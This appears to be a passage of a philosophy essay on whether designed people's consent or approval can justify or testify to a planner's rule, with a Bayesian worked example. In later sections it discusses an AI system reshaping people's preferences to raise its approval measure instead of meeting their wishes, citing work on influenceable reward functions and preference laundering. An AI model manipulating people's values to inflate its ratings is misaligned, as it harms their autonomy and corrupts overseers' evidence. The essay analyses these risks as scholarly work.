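On Baron's account, manipulative people steer others too much or towards the wrong ends, and making sure that someone doesn't enjoy cruelty seems to do neither. Parents also begin shaping what a child likes long before they can reason with her. So the trouble with designers can't just be that they don't ask first. A better objection to the planner is that he made people indifferent to self-rule to keep his administration in place.

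The seriousness of this wrong is less clear. In his 2023 paper, Chomanski argues that it should not generally be a crime, with a possible exception for extreme servility. He imagines a professor who wants an intellectual heir and deliberately fails to tell a trusting student about good careers outside philosophy. The professor acts wrongly, but locking him up would be excessive. Slipping the student a mind-control pill would be much worse, because the pill would override capacities she already has. Designers can't override the capacities of someone who has no mind yet, so Chomanski compares them to a professor who gradually instils a love of philosophy in a first-year student with no career plans, then gives her the same one-sided advice.

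The comparison gives some support to the idea that the planner's act was less bad than that of the psychologists who destroyed Sweet Sally's values. It is less useful for judging how bad his project was overall, because Chomanski's student may miss a good career in journalism, whereas the planner was trying to secure power over 10,000 people.

### Derivative desires and disrespect

A willing servant wants to vacuum because someone else wants a clean floor. Bales calls such desires derivative, and argues that a person whose desires all depend on someone else's is hardly governing herself. Schwitzgebel and Garza make a similar point about Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler devoted to pleasing Bertie Wooster. If Wooster irrationally prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, Jeeves must have the same circular preferences.

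Bales uses derivative desires to explain how a creator can impair someone's autonomy when the laws of physics do not. He thinks an outside influence on a person's desires is illegitimate if it disrespects that person's agency, and only an agent can show such disrespect. A designer shows it by making all of someone's desires serve the designer's own, or by making someone who will lack self-respect.

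In an earlier paper, Musiał argued that choosing someone's desires before they exist is enough to impair their autonomy. Bales doubts this, and suspects that designers can preserve a person's autonomy if they choose goals with that person's flourishing in mind and leave them plenty of freedom in how to pursue those goals.

The designed woman's desires are not derivative, since she wants safe streets for her own sake and her children's, and would still want them if the planner lost interest in the settlement. But Bales also thinks a person's autonomy suffers if she has her desires, whatever they are, because they serve her creator's interests. On this view, the designed woman's autonomy suffers if the planner designed her to secure his own rule.

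This part of Bales's argument makes the planner's wrong hard to separate from the woman's lack of autonomy. He can call the wrong a loss of autonomy because he thinks autonomy depends partly on how other people treat someone. But if her loss consists only in the planner's disrespect, it isn't clear why her doctor or her neighbours should take her choices less seriously.

### Habermas and the designed child

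Jürgen Habermas thought that designing a child would damage the child's relationship with the designers. In *The Future of Human Nature*, he contrasts genetic design with upbringing. If a girl's parents push her to play the violin, she can quarrel with them, and as an adult she can examine what they did critically and put it behind her. If they had designed her genome, she couldn't respond in this way. They would have made a decision about her that she couldn't reverse and could never have made about them. Habermas feared that this would weaken both her sense of having authored her own life and her sense of being her designers' equal. He made an exception for preventing severe illness, because parents can reasonably presume that the child would agree.

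Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who defends what he calls liberal eugenics, denies that genes deserve this special treatment. If parents may encourage a trait through upbringing, he argues, they may also encourage it through genes, as long as they don't reduce the child's freedom to choose her own way of life. A gene for perfect pitch wouldn't force a girl to become a violinist any more than violin lessons would. Early upbringing can be irreversible too. A child who grows up speaking only Finnish can't later choose another first language.

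Agar's reply is convincing about perfect pitch, but it doesn't help the planner much. The planner used both genes and upbringing to make one way of thinking about government very unlikely, which may violate Agar's condition. Habermas's worry about equality is also more pressing in the settlement than in most families, because the planner shaped the woman's view of his administration and she has no power to change how he governs. But giving her a vote would reduce that inequality without changing her genes. So much of what troubles Habermas here depends on how the planner governs her now, and her double has the same kind of government.

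### Consent that comes afterwards

The planner couldn't ask the residents for consent before they existed, but he might say that they consented later. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, consider a similar defence of how a company treats Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain. The company builds her using scans of thousands of volunteers. It repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped into the real world, and whenever she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. By the end she deeply holds the values the company chose, and they feel authentic to her. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her, including brainwashing her and giving her no say in the rules she lives under. They don't claim that aligning such a system ethically is impossible.

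If the company appealed to Emma's consent, Bradley and Saad would object that this consent has a "start-up problem", because the company needed it before beginning the process that produced it. They add that Emma couldn't give informed consent while the company was deceiving her. They also think the company would need unusually good evidence of her consent, since the treatment harms her and isn't mainly for her benefit. Doctors similarly need stronger evidence of consent from someone donating a kidney to a stranger than from someone having routine treatment.

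The planner can deal with the last two points more easily than Emma's company can. He can let the residents read his files, and he can show that they have good lives. But he can't solve the start-up problem. Emma's company altered a mind that already existed, so it could have asked her first, whereas there was nobody in the settlement to ask.

The same is true of every child, however, and most people don't think all parents act wrongly. The start-up problem therefore shows that the planner needs a justification for creating the residents other than their consent, but not that creating them was wrong.

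Later approval doesn't seem able to replace the missing consent. Suppose a toddler screams through a vaccination and thanks her parents for it twenty years later. The vaccination was already justified because it protected her, and it would have been even if she had grown up to resent it. If later approval could make creating someone permissible, designers could justify any design by including approval in it, as the restaurant could by making the cow want to be eaten.

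### Kavka's slave child

The planner might give up on consent and argue that he hasn't harmed anyone. If he hadn't carried out his plan, the designed woman wouldn't have existed, so he hasn't deprived her of a freer life. Her life is worth living, so it is hard to say how creating her made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It arises whenever an act seems to wrong someone who would never have existed without it.

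In a 1982 paper, Gregory Kavka described a couple who conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery. They would not otherwise have had the child, and its life as a slave is still worth living. Kavka thought they acted wrongly, and few readers disagree. To explain why, he adapted Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, so that it also forbids treating the *creation* of people merely as a means.

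Bales uses Kavka's case to challenge the argument that willing servants have nothing to complain about. He thinks people can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. For example, a husband might change his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table because he thinks she should eat something healthier. Even if she enjoys the meal just as much, he shouldn't have changed her order.

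Bales draws on an account by the philosopher Doran Smolkin to explain what is wrong with creating the slave child. On this account, people wrong someone by creating her if her life will lack one of the central goods a person needs to flourish. Autonomy is one of these goods, and the slave child will have very little of it.

Smolkin's account is less clearly a problem for the planner, because the designed woman chooses her own husband, job and friends. Kavka's rule may be more of a problem. If the planner created the residents only to have contented subjects, he treated their creation merely as a means. If he also cared whether they would flourish, he may not have broken the rule, even though he expected to benefit.

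The fact that the residents are glad to exist doesn't show that it was right to design them either. Schwitzgebel imagines parents who have a child only because they plan to give it nine happy years, kill it painlessly and spend their money on other things. The child might prefer this life to never having existed, but the parents still act wrongly.

The non-identity problem can only help to defend the act of creation. The man who buys Kavka's slave child can't justify refusing to free her on the grounds that she wouldn't otherwise have existed, since she would still exist if he freed her. Similarly, the planner can't justify refusing to hold an election this spring by saying that the woman would otherwise never have been born, since she would be the same person if he let her vote.

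### Can the planner cite their approval?

A man who lies constantly seems to have no business blaming his friend for a lie, even if the friend deserves blame. Philosophers say he lacks standing to blame. In *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012), Todd used this idea to argue for incompatibilism. It seems outrageous for a creator to arrange a deterministic world so that a man will steal, and then blame him for stealing. But a compatibilist may have to say that the thief deserves blame, and then has to explain why the creator can't blame him. The creator need not be a hypocrite, since he may never have stolen anything. Todd thinks the better explanation is that the thief isn't blameworthy.

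A compatibilist can answer that the creator lacks standing to blame the thief because he was involved in the theft. If a woman talks her brother into shoplifting, she has no standing to blame him for it, but he may still be responsible and their parents may still blame him. This answer is less satisfying if the creator had an excellent reason for arranging the theft and so did nothing wrong.

Todd's argument about blame could be extended to approval. Perhaps the planner lacks standing to cite the residents' approval in his own defence, because he produced it. The fault would lie in his use of their approval, so other people could still appeal to it. Suppose a father pressures his son into joining the family firm and, when a relative criticises him, replies that the son is very happy there. The reply is irritating coming from the father, but it wouldn't be if the son's wife said it.

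The problem with this extension is that justifying an act is different from blaming someone. It matters who does the blaming, but a good justification remains good whoever offers it. Suppose a burglar smashes a window, sees that the house is on fire and carries a baby out. Saving the baby justified going in, and the burglar can offer that justification himself. Likewise, if the residents' approval justified denying them a vote, the planner could cite that approval.

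Suppose the planner dies and his daughter inherits the administration. She had no part in designing anyone, so she hasn't lost any standing. If standing were the only problem, she could defend refusing to hold elections by pointing out how content everyone is. But her refusal seems no more acceptable than her father's. Liking a government is different from giving it permission to rule without elections, no matter who cites the approval.

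So the extension may explain why the planner's boasts about his contented residents are so galling, but it doesn't explain why their approval fails to justify what he did. Their approval can fail to excuse him while the woman keeps full authority over her own life. It would therefore go too far to take Todd's reasoning further and say that the planner can't cite their approval because it has no authority at all.

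If the daughter offered elections, each resident could decline to vote. But the 9,700 contented residents could not give up the vote on behalf of the other 300. The same is true in the unplanned settlement.

### Respecting the choices of designed people

The case for giving designed people full authority over their own lives begins with the fact that they are otherwise like everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. They use this principle to defend the rights of some possible AI systems, and they deny that such systems would have weaker claims on us because we made them. The principle also applies to the two women, since the designed one understands a decision to leave her husband or refuse a blood transfusion as well as her double does, and she is the one who must live with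 the results.

Overriding her choices would also penalize her for something the planner did. Someone else would have to decide how she should live, and would repeat much of what was objectionable about the planner's conduct.

The best argument against giving her this authority is that we respect people's choices partly to protect them from being controlled by others. If a designer has built his own wishes into someone, respecting her choices may just help him control her. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine AI soldiers who are as funny and intelligent as the human soldiers they serve with and look forward to seeing their loved ones after the war. But their programming makes them sacrifice themselves to prevent even a small risk to a human, and they can't change it. One of them would throw himself in front of a truck that had only a 5 per cent chance of killing a human comrade, and he would call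 this honour. If a medic could hold him back but let him go out of respect for his choice, she would be doing what his manufacturer wanted.

It is hard to believe that the medic should simply let him jump. Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that the talking cow can properly consent to being made into steaks, because it has had no real chance to discover other values. They also think Sun Probe's freedom is impaired, though they allow that it may have some.

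But the medic would have similar reasons to hold back a human soldier raised in a cult that taught him his life was worthless, even though nobody had designed him. In both cases, the sacrifice is out of all proportion and the soldier has never been able to consider any other way of living. These reasons justify stopping him for now and giving him time, information and other options, but not taking over his life. If Sun Probe's engineers could call it back for ten years of school and travel, perhaps they should. If it still wanted to fly into the Sun after that, it would be hard to justify stopping it again.

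The designed residents already have much of what the medic would want to give the soldier. They can follow an argument and change their minds, and their contentment doesn't require them to throw their lives away. Someone who worries that they haven't considered other forms of government can tell them about some, and can do the same for residents of the unplanned settlement. The planner's involvement is a good reason to make sure the designed residents have read his files, but not a good reason to overrule them afterwards.

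Respecting someone's choice doesn't always require helping her carry it out. In Adams's story, a diner named Arthur is horrified by the cow's offer to be eaten and asks for a green salad. His refusal disappoints the cow but doesn't violate its authority over its own life, because that authority never included a right to be eaten.

Authority over one's own life also does not include authority over other people's lives. If designed people vote, a planner can gain power over his neighbours by creating thousands of voters who agree with him. That is a serious objection to letting anyone create such voters, and it might justify special protection for the 300 dissenters. But it doesn't affect whether a doctor may give the designed woman a blood transfusion she has refused.

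## Whether the approval of designed people is evidence that their world is good

Even if the designed woman has full authority over her own life, a visitor deciding whether to copy the settlement's administration back home needs evidence that it is good. Her approval gives him some only if she would have been less likely to approve of a bad administration. If she would have been just as likely to approve of a bad one, her approval is no evidence, even if the administration is in fact good.

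For this purpose, an administration is good if it meets some standard other than popularity, such as keeping people healthy and treating them fairly.

### A worked example

Suppose the visitor has seen many unelected administrations and, before talking to anyone, thinks the probability that this one is good is 0.30. He then asks a random resident, and she approves. His new estimate should depend on how often people like her approve of good administrations and how often they approve of bad ones.

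Suppose blind causes have produced people who approve of 80 per cent of good administrations and 40 per cent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 administrations, 300 would be good, and such a person would approve of 240 of them. She would also approve of 280 of the 700 bad ones. So 240 of her 520 approvals would be correct, and the visitor should raise his estimate from 0.3 to 240/520, or about 0.46. The same calculation, an application of Bayes' theorem, works for other kinds of judges.

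| Who approves | Approves if the world is good | Approves if the world is bad | Probability that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person shaped by blind causes | 80% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Person designed to approve of anything | 99% | 99% | 0.30 |
| Person designed to judge well | 90% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Designed person, with an even chance of either design | 94.5% | 54.5% | 0.43 |

The last row is for a visitor who knows that someone designed the woman but has no idea which design she has. Her approval is still some evidence that the administration is good, because she may be a good judge. Her disapproval would be much stronger evidence that it is bad. Someone designed to approve of anything hardly ever disapproves, so a complaint would suggest both that she judges well and that the administration is bad. It would lower the visitor's estimate from 0.30 to about 0.05.

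The strength of approval as evidence depends only on how often people would approve of their world if it were good and how often they would if it were bad. A designer can make the difference between these two rates larger than undesigned causes would, or remove it. For example, trainers teach sniffer dogs to sit beside explosives and ignore everything else, so a sniffer dog sitting down is better evidence of explosives than a stray doing the same.

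The designed woman and her double have the same psychology, and therefore the same rates. A visitor who knew those rates would have no reason to prefer the double's opinion. But visitors rarely know the rates, and a person's history can help them guess. A planner, unlike natural selection, may have a motive to create people who approve of anything. A visitor who knows only how the two women came to exist should therefore trust the designed one less. Her history should matter less to him as he learns more about how she judges things.

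### Ten thousand approvals

The visitor could ask all 10,000 residents instead of one. If residents approved at the 80 and 40 per cent rates independently of one another, each approval would double the odds that the administration is good, and ten approvals in a row would take the probability above 0.99.

The designed residents don't judge independently, because they all have the same designer. Suppose again that the visitor thinks the two designs equally likely, and then learns that a large majority of residents approve. If the administration is good, a large majority would approve under either design. If it is bad, they would approve only if the designer had made them approve of anything, which has a probability of one half. The probability that the administration is good is therefore 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or about 0.46. A single approval had already raised it to 0.43, so the other 9,999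 add only 0.03.

Asking more residents protects the visitor against having picked an unusual one, but not against a mistake or a trick that affects all of them. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to assure himself that its contents are true.

If the visitor knew the rates exactly, he could also learn from the size of the majority. About 9,000 approvals would suggest good judges in a good world, while 9,900 would suggest people who approve of anything, and his estimate would return to 0.30. People already reason this way about a president who wins 99 per cent of the vote.

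The unplanned residents also share causes, such as their ancestry and schools. If those causes had made them tolerant of any government, the number who approve would be no more reassuring than it is among the designed residents. In both settlements, the visitor has evidence closer to that of one witness than to that of 10,000 independent witnesses.

### Blind causes and evolutionary debunking

The worked example assumes that blind causes make people moderately good judges. A well-known argument in Street (2006), *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, challenges this assumption. Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that saw an act's danger to their survival as a reason to do it, or kinship as a reason to hurt someone, would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more like social insects, she suggests, we might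 be devoted to the whole community and see our own survival as good only when it was useful to others. Evolution without a planner could therefore have produced people about as loyal as a planner could want.

Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever attitudes anyone has or would have on reflection. A realist has to explain how natural selection is related to these independent truths. If the two are unrelated, our values could be mostly correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compares forming values this way to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

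The realist could answer that ancestors who grasped the truth about value survived better because they grasped it. Street thinks there is a simpler and more informative explanation. Believing that favours deserve to be returned helped our ancestors because it made them return favours, much as a reflex helps by pulling a hand away from a hot surface. The belief would have helped them whether or not it was true.

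If Street is right that selection has no connection with independent truths about value, a realist can't assume the 80 and 40 per cent rates. Unplanned people might be just as likely to approve of a bad world as a good one, and their approval would then leave the visitor's credence at 0.30, as it would if someone had designed them to approve of anything.

Street considers the objection that people can correct their inherited values by thinking about them. She answers that we can only test some of our values against others, which natural selection has also influenced. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. The designed woman faces the same problem, because she would test her approval of the administration against other values that her planner chose.

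But actual designed people might have less to make them question their values than the rest of us do. Natural selection seems to have left people with conflicting values, such as loyalty to their own group and sympathy for strangers, and these conflicts often make people reconsider. A careful planner could choose values that never conflict. The two settlements don't differ in this way, since their residents match.

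Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate debunking with a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief may still be true (one species of baobab grows wild there), but it is no longer justified, because the pill would have made you believe this whether or not it was true.

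When a pill gives you a belief, whether the pill had a designer matters less than whether the process that made it responded to the truth. You would have no more reason to trust the effects of a pill that formed by accident in a pond than those of one designed without regard for the truth. But if a careful botanist had made the pill to teach people true facts about trees, you could reasonably go on believing what it had taught you. The same test applies to values, whether a designer or blind causes produced them.

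Street's argument remains controversial. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, which defends the argument, reports the philosopher Katia Vavova's objection that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. *Rescuing tracking theories of morality* defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts. Dale and Saad point out that arguments against all our values at once are probably the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs. They distinguish these arguments from local ones, which target particular values, such as favouring our own species.

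A local argument could be useful in the settlements. The visitor can check whether the clinics cure people without relying on anybody's values, but he can't check in the same way whether people are right not to mind having no vote. Suppose natural selection favoured deference because rulers killed rebels. That would explain why the unplanned woman doesn't mind, without giving anyone a reason to think she is right. Her approval would then be weak evidence about elections, just as her designed double's is, but both women would still be good witnesses about the clinics.

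Street avoids her own dilemma by rejecting realism. On one antirealist view she describes, people have a reason to do something if they would judge that they had one after balancing all their value judgements as well as they could. If the designed woman would never come to care about self-rule, however long she thought about it, on this view she has no reason to want it. But this doesn't help the visitor, because his neighbours have different attitudes, and what is good by the woman's standards may be bad by theirs.

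### Adaptive preferences

People can also come to like their circumstances because the circumstances have changed what they want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster called these changed wants adaptive preferences. The title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Nobody manipulates the fox, and he doesn't set out to change his own mind. Elster contrasted this unnoticed process with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

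In an ordinary town without elections, a woman might want a vote at twenty, realise she will never have one, and lose interest by thirty. If people adapt like this to most things, they will approve of bad administrations almost as often as good ones. If they approved of 80 per cent of good administrations and 70 per cent of bad ones, for example, their approval would raise the visitor's estimate of the probability that their administration is good only from 0.30 to about 0.33, even though nobody had planned the adaptation.

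Someone who adapts to everything could even be a worse judge than the designed woman. If the clinics declined slowly over twenty years, this person's standards would decline with them. The designed woman likes the administration partly because of the clinics, and her standards for clinics are settled, so she would get angry about the decline.

Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. A man who has lived in both the city and the country, and prefers the country, may have learned from the experience. One way to tell the difference is to see what happens when the missing option becomes available. If someone lowered the branch, the fox would probably want the grapes after all. If an administration offers elections and people who had never seemed interested queue to vote, their earlier indifference was probably adaptive.

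This test is less helpful with designed people. They might ignore the elections because their planner chose people who would, so their continued indifference wouldn't show that they had learned anything. Blind causes can have the same effect if they produce people who never cared about voting.

### When one system chooses the world and its judges

The worked example assumes that the quality of the administration had no effect on who was there to judge it. This may be false if the same planner chooses both the administration and the residents. Suppose that planners with good administrations leave people as blind causes made them, because 80 per cent will approve anyway, while planners with bad administrations design people who approve of anything. Approval is then more common under bad administrations, so a visitor who hears a resident approve should lower his estimate of the probability that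 the administration is good from 0.30 to about 0.26.

This reasoning can also work in a planner's favour. A planner with bad clinics won't want to create people who get angry about bad clinics, just as a company that makes bad fridges won't want to offer a ten-year guarantee. If the visitor learns that the residents would have complained if the clinics had closed, he has a further reason to believe that the planner expected to keep them open. He can't conclude the same about elections, because the planner chose people who would be unlikely to miss them.

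An AI system might choose both the world and the people who judge it, even if nobody wanted docile people. Suppose that engineers tell a system to satisfy human values, and measure its success by how many residents are content with their government. 3,000 of the residents want elections. The system could satisfy them by holding elections or by persuading them not to want any. If persuasion is easier, the system has a reason to choose it. When the people don't exist yet, choosing their values might be easier still, since nobody has to give up a wish they already have.

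*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, sets out a mathematical model of this problem. Engineers usually represent what people want by a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and assume that it stays fixed. In Carroll and colleagues' model, an AI system's actions can change the reward function. They show that methods which assume fixed preferences may implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways those people may not want. They also compare eight definitions of serving people whose preferences change, and find that all eight either tend to cause undesirable influence or are too cautious.

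Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, explain this result by asking whose judgement each method relies on. A system that infers what people want from their demonstrations prioritises their early preferences, while one that learns from their ratings prioritises the preferences they have after interacting with it. A recommender system prioritises whatever engages them at the moment. Carroll and colleagues propose a much more cautious rule, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, and that in practice the rule would probably recommend it very often.

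In Kanwal and Tran's model, the state of the world, a person's beliefs about it, and her preferences can all change at every step. How they are likely to change depends on their present state, what the system does, and how its designers have arranged the interaction. Kanwal and Tran want a system to improve people's well-being while respecting limits on how it may change them. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with how things went, judging by her preferences at the end. Another, inner coherence, limits the conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and deeper values.

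A planner could get around both limits much as he could get around Christman's test, by choosing people who will endorse their lives and whose wants rarely conflict. Kanwal and Tran would also limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences. That limit could stop a system from talking 3,000 people out of wanting elections. But it compares a person's new preferences with her old ones, and someone who doesn't exist yet has no old ones. The comparison with doing nothing has the same problem, because if the planner had done nothing, there would be no residents to prefer anything.

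Another option is to judge designed populations by the values of people who were alive before the system began. The system can't make that standard easier to meet by creating different people. But it would also preserve the earlier generation's mistakes. For example, many Europeans in 1750 would have been appalled to see women voting.

People's beliefs and preferences already change when they use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes laboratory studies in which talking to AI systems measurably changed people's beliefs. In experiments, the systems were often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which long interaction gradually builds a system's objectives into its users' preferences.

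Kanwal and Tran don't think influence on preferences is bad in itself, and point out that schools and public health campaigns aim at it openly. But even harmless influence makes ratings harder to interpret. If a system affects the preferences of the people who rate it, rising ratings may mean that it serves them better or that they have come to want what it provides.

### Approval as part of a good life

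So far, this section has treated approval as evidence that people's lives are good. Someone could object that being satisfied with one's life is a large part of what makes it good. When a woman says that a massage feels pleasant, her word is enough to establish that it does. On this view, a world with 9,700 contented residents is good partly because they are content, whatever made them so.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner accepts some of this. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that people's lives go well if they are happy with them, provided that their happiness is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. If a woman is happy in her marriage only because she doesn't know that her husband is deceiving her, her happiness is a poor measure of how well her life is going. Sumner has similar doubts about the happiness of people whose standards come from indoctrination, or who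 expect very little because they have never had much.

The planner can meet the information condition by letting the residents read his files. The autonomy condition is harder to apply, because philosophers disagree about whether designed people are autonomous. If design counts as a kind of programming, the designed woman's happiness fails Sumner's test, while her double's happiness may pass it.

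It is hard to believe that none of her happiness would then count. When her daughter recovers from pneumonia, her relief makes that day better for her, whoever chose her genome. Sumner's condition is more plausible for her judgment of her life as a whole, because that judgment depends on her standards, and a planner can make her satisfied by giving her low ones.

Even if all the residents' happiness counts, it may not help the visitor, because some of it comes from their temperament and he can copy only the administration. Contentment also probably isn't the only thing that makes a life good. A planner who thought it was could close the clinics and choose people who don't mind being ill.

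### Checks for an outsider

The visitor has no table of approval rates for the residents, but he can look for signs of them, and he would learn most from how people react when things get worse. If a flood closed the clinics for three months and approval fell from 97 to 60 per cent, the residents were probably responding to the clinics, which would be unlikely if approval stayed at 97. He shouldn't close the clinics to find out, but he could look for past accidents or compare districts with better and worse services. He could also invite some residents to live elsewhere for a year, then ask them again. Asking residents to imagine a worse administration is easier, but people often predict their own reactions badly.

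The visitor also has to look at the feature he is worried about. A planner could create people who complain loudly about waiting times at clinics but never about how officials gain power. Their complaints might make their silence about elections look like a considered opinion. To test whether it is, he would need to know how they reacted when the administration closed a newspaper or jailed a critic.

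The planner's files could show what he was selecting for, such as people who would approve of his administration or people who would notice if something went wrong. The candidates he rejected may be especially revealing. If he discarded thousands of genomes because the resulting adults would have demanded elections, then people likely to disagree with him about elections had little chance of being born.

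The visitor should also find out who made which decision, and when. Suppose one group chose the administration and a second group, without knowing what the first had decided, chose people who would judge well. Nobody could then have matched the worst administration with the most tolerant residents. Secrecy would be a bad sign. Dale and Saad describe how an AI system might discover that someone had hidden debunking arguments from it, and infer that those arguments would have given it reason to change its values. A resident who found that records had been locked away could reason similarly.

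The visitor won't find design records for an unplanned settlement, but can still ask which attitudes its history made more common. If that history shows that dissenters tended to leave or die young, the approval of those who remain is weaker evidence that the settlement is good.

The visitor could then ask people whom the planner didn't choose. If three independent judges with the 80 and 40 per cent approval rates all approved, his estimate would rise from 0.30 to about 0.77. If he didn't know how the planner had designed the 10,000 residents, learning that most of them approved could raise it only to 0.46.

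Dale and Saad apply a similar idea to AI by proposing a parliament of systems with different outlooks, which could act only when its members largely agreed. They hope that an argument that misled some members would not mislead all of them. They suggest that members might have to reason and vote separately, because debate could lead to groupthink or collusion. Their toy example uses three copies of GPT-4, perhaps with one trained to respond as a utilitarian, another as a believer in moral duties and the third as a defender of common-sense morality. Three copies of one model would share most of their training, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than one might expect from their different labels. Dale and Saad also mention varying architecture and training data, which should make the systems more independent.

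The judgments of human outsiders also have shared causes. If natural selection has misled everyone about deference to rulers, judges from ten countries could all make the same mistake. They could also lose their independence during the visit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that people find an AI system's content more persuasive when they interact with the system for longer and in more personal ways. Judges who spent a year talking to the system that designed the residents might come to agree with the residents because the system had persuaded them.

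If the outsiders disapprove while the residents approve, the visitor still has to find out why. The residents know the place better, and the outsiders may dislike it only because it is unfamiliar. If an outsider complains that the administration jailed a critic, the visitor can investigate and ask the residents what they think of the jailing. If the outsider complains that the evenings are dull, the visitor may learn more by asking what the outsider usually does at home.
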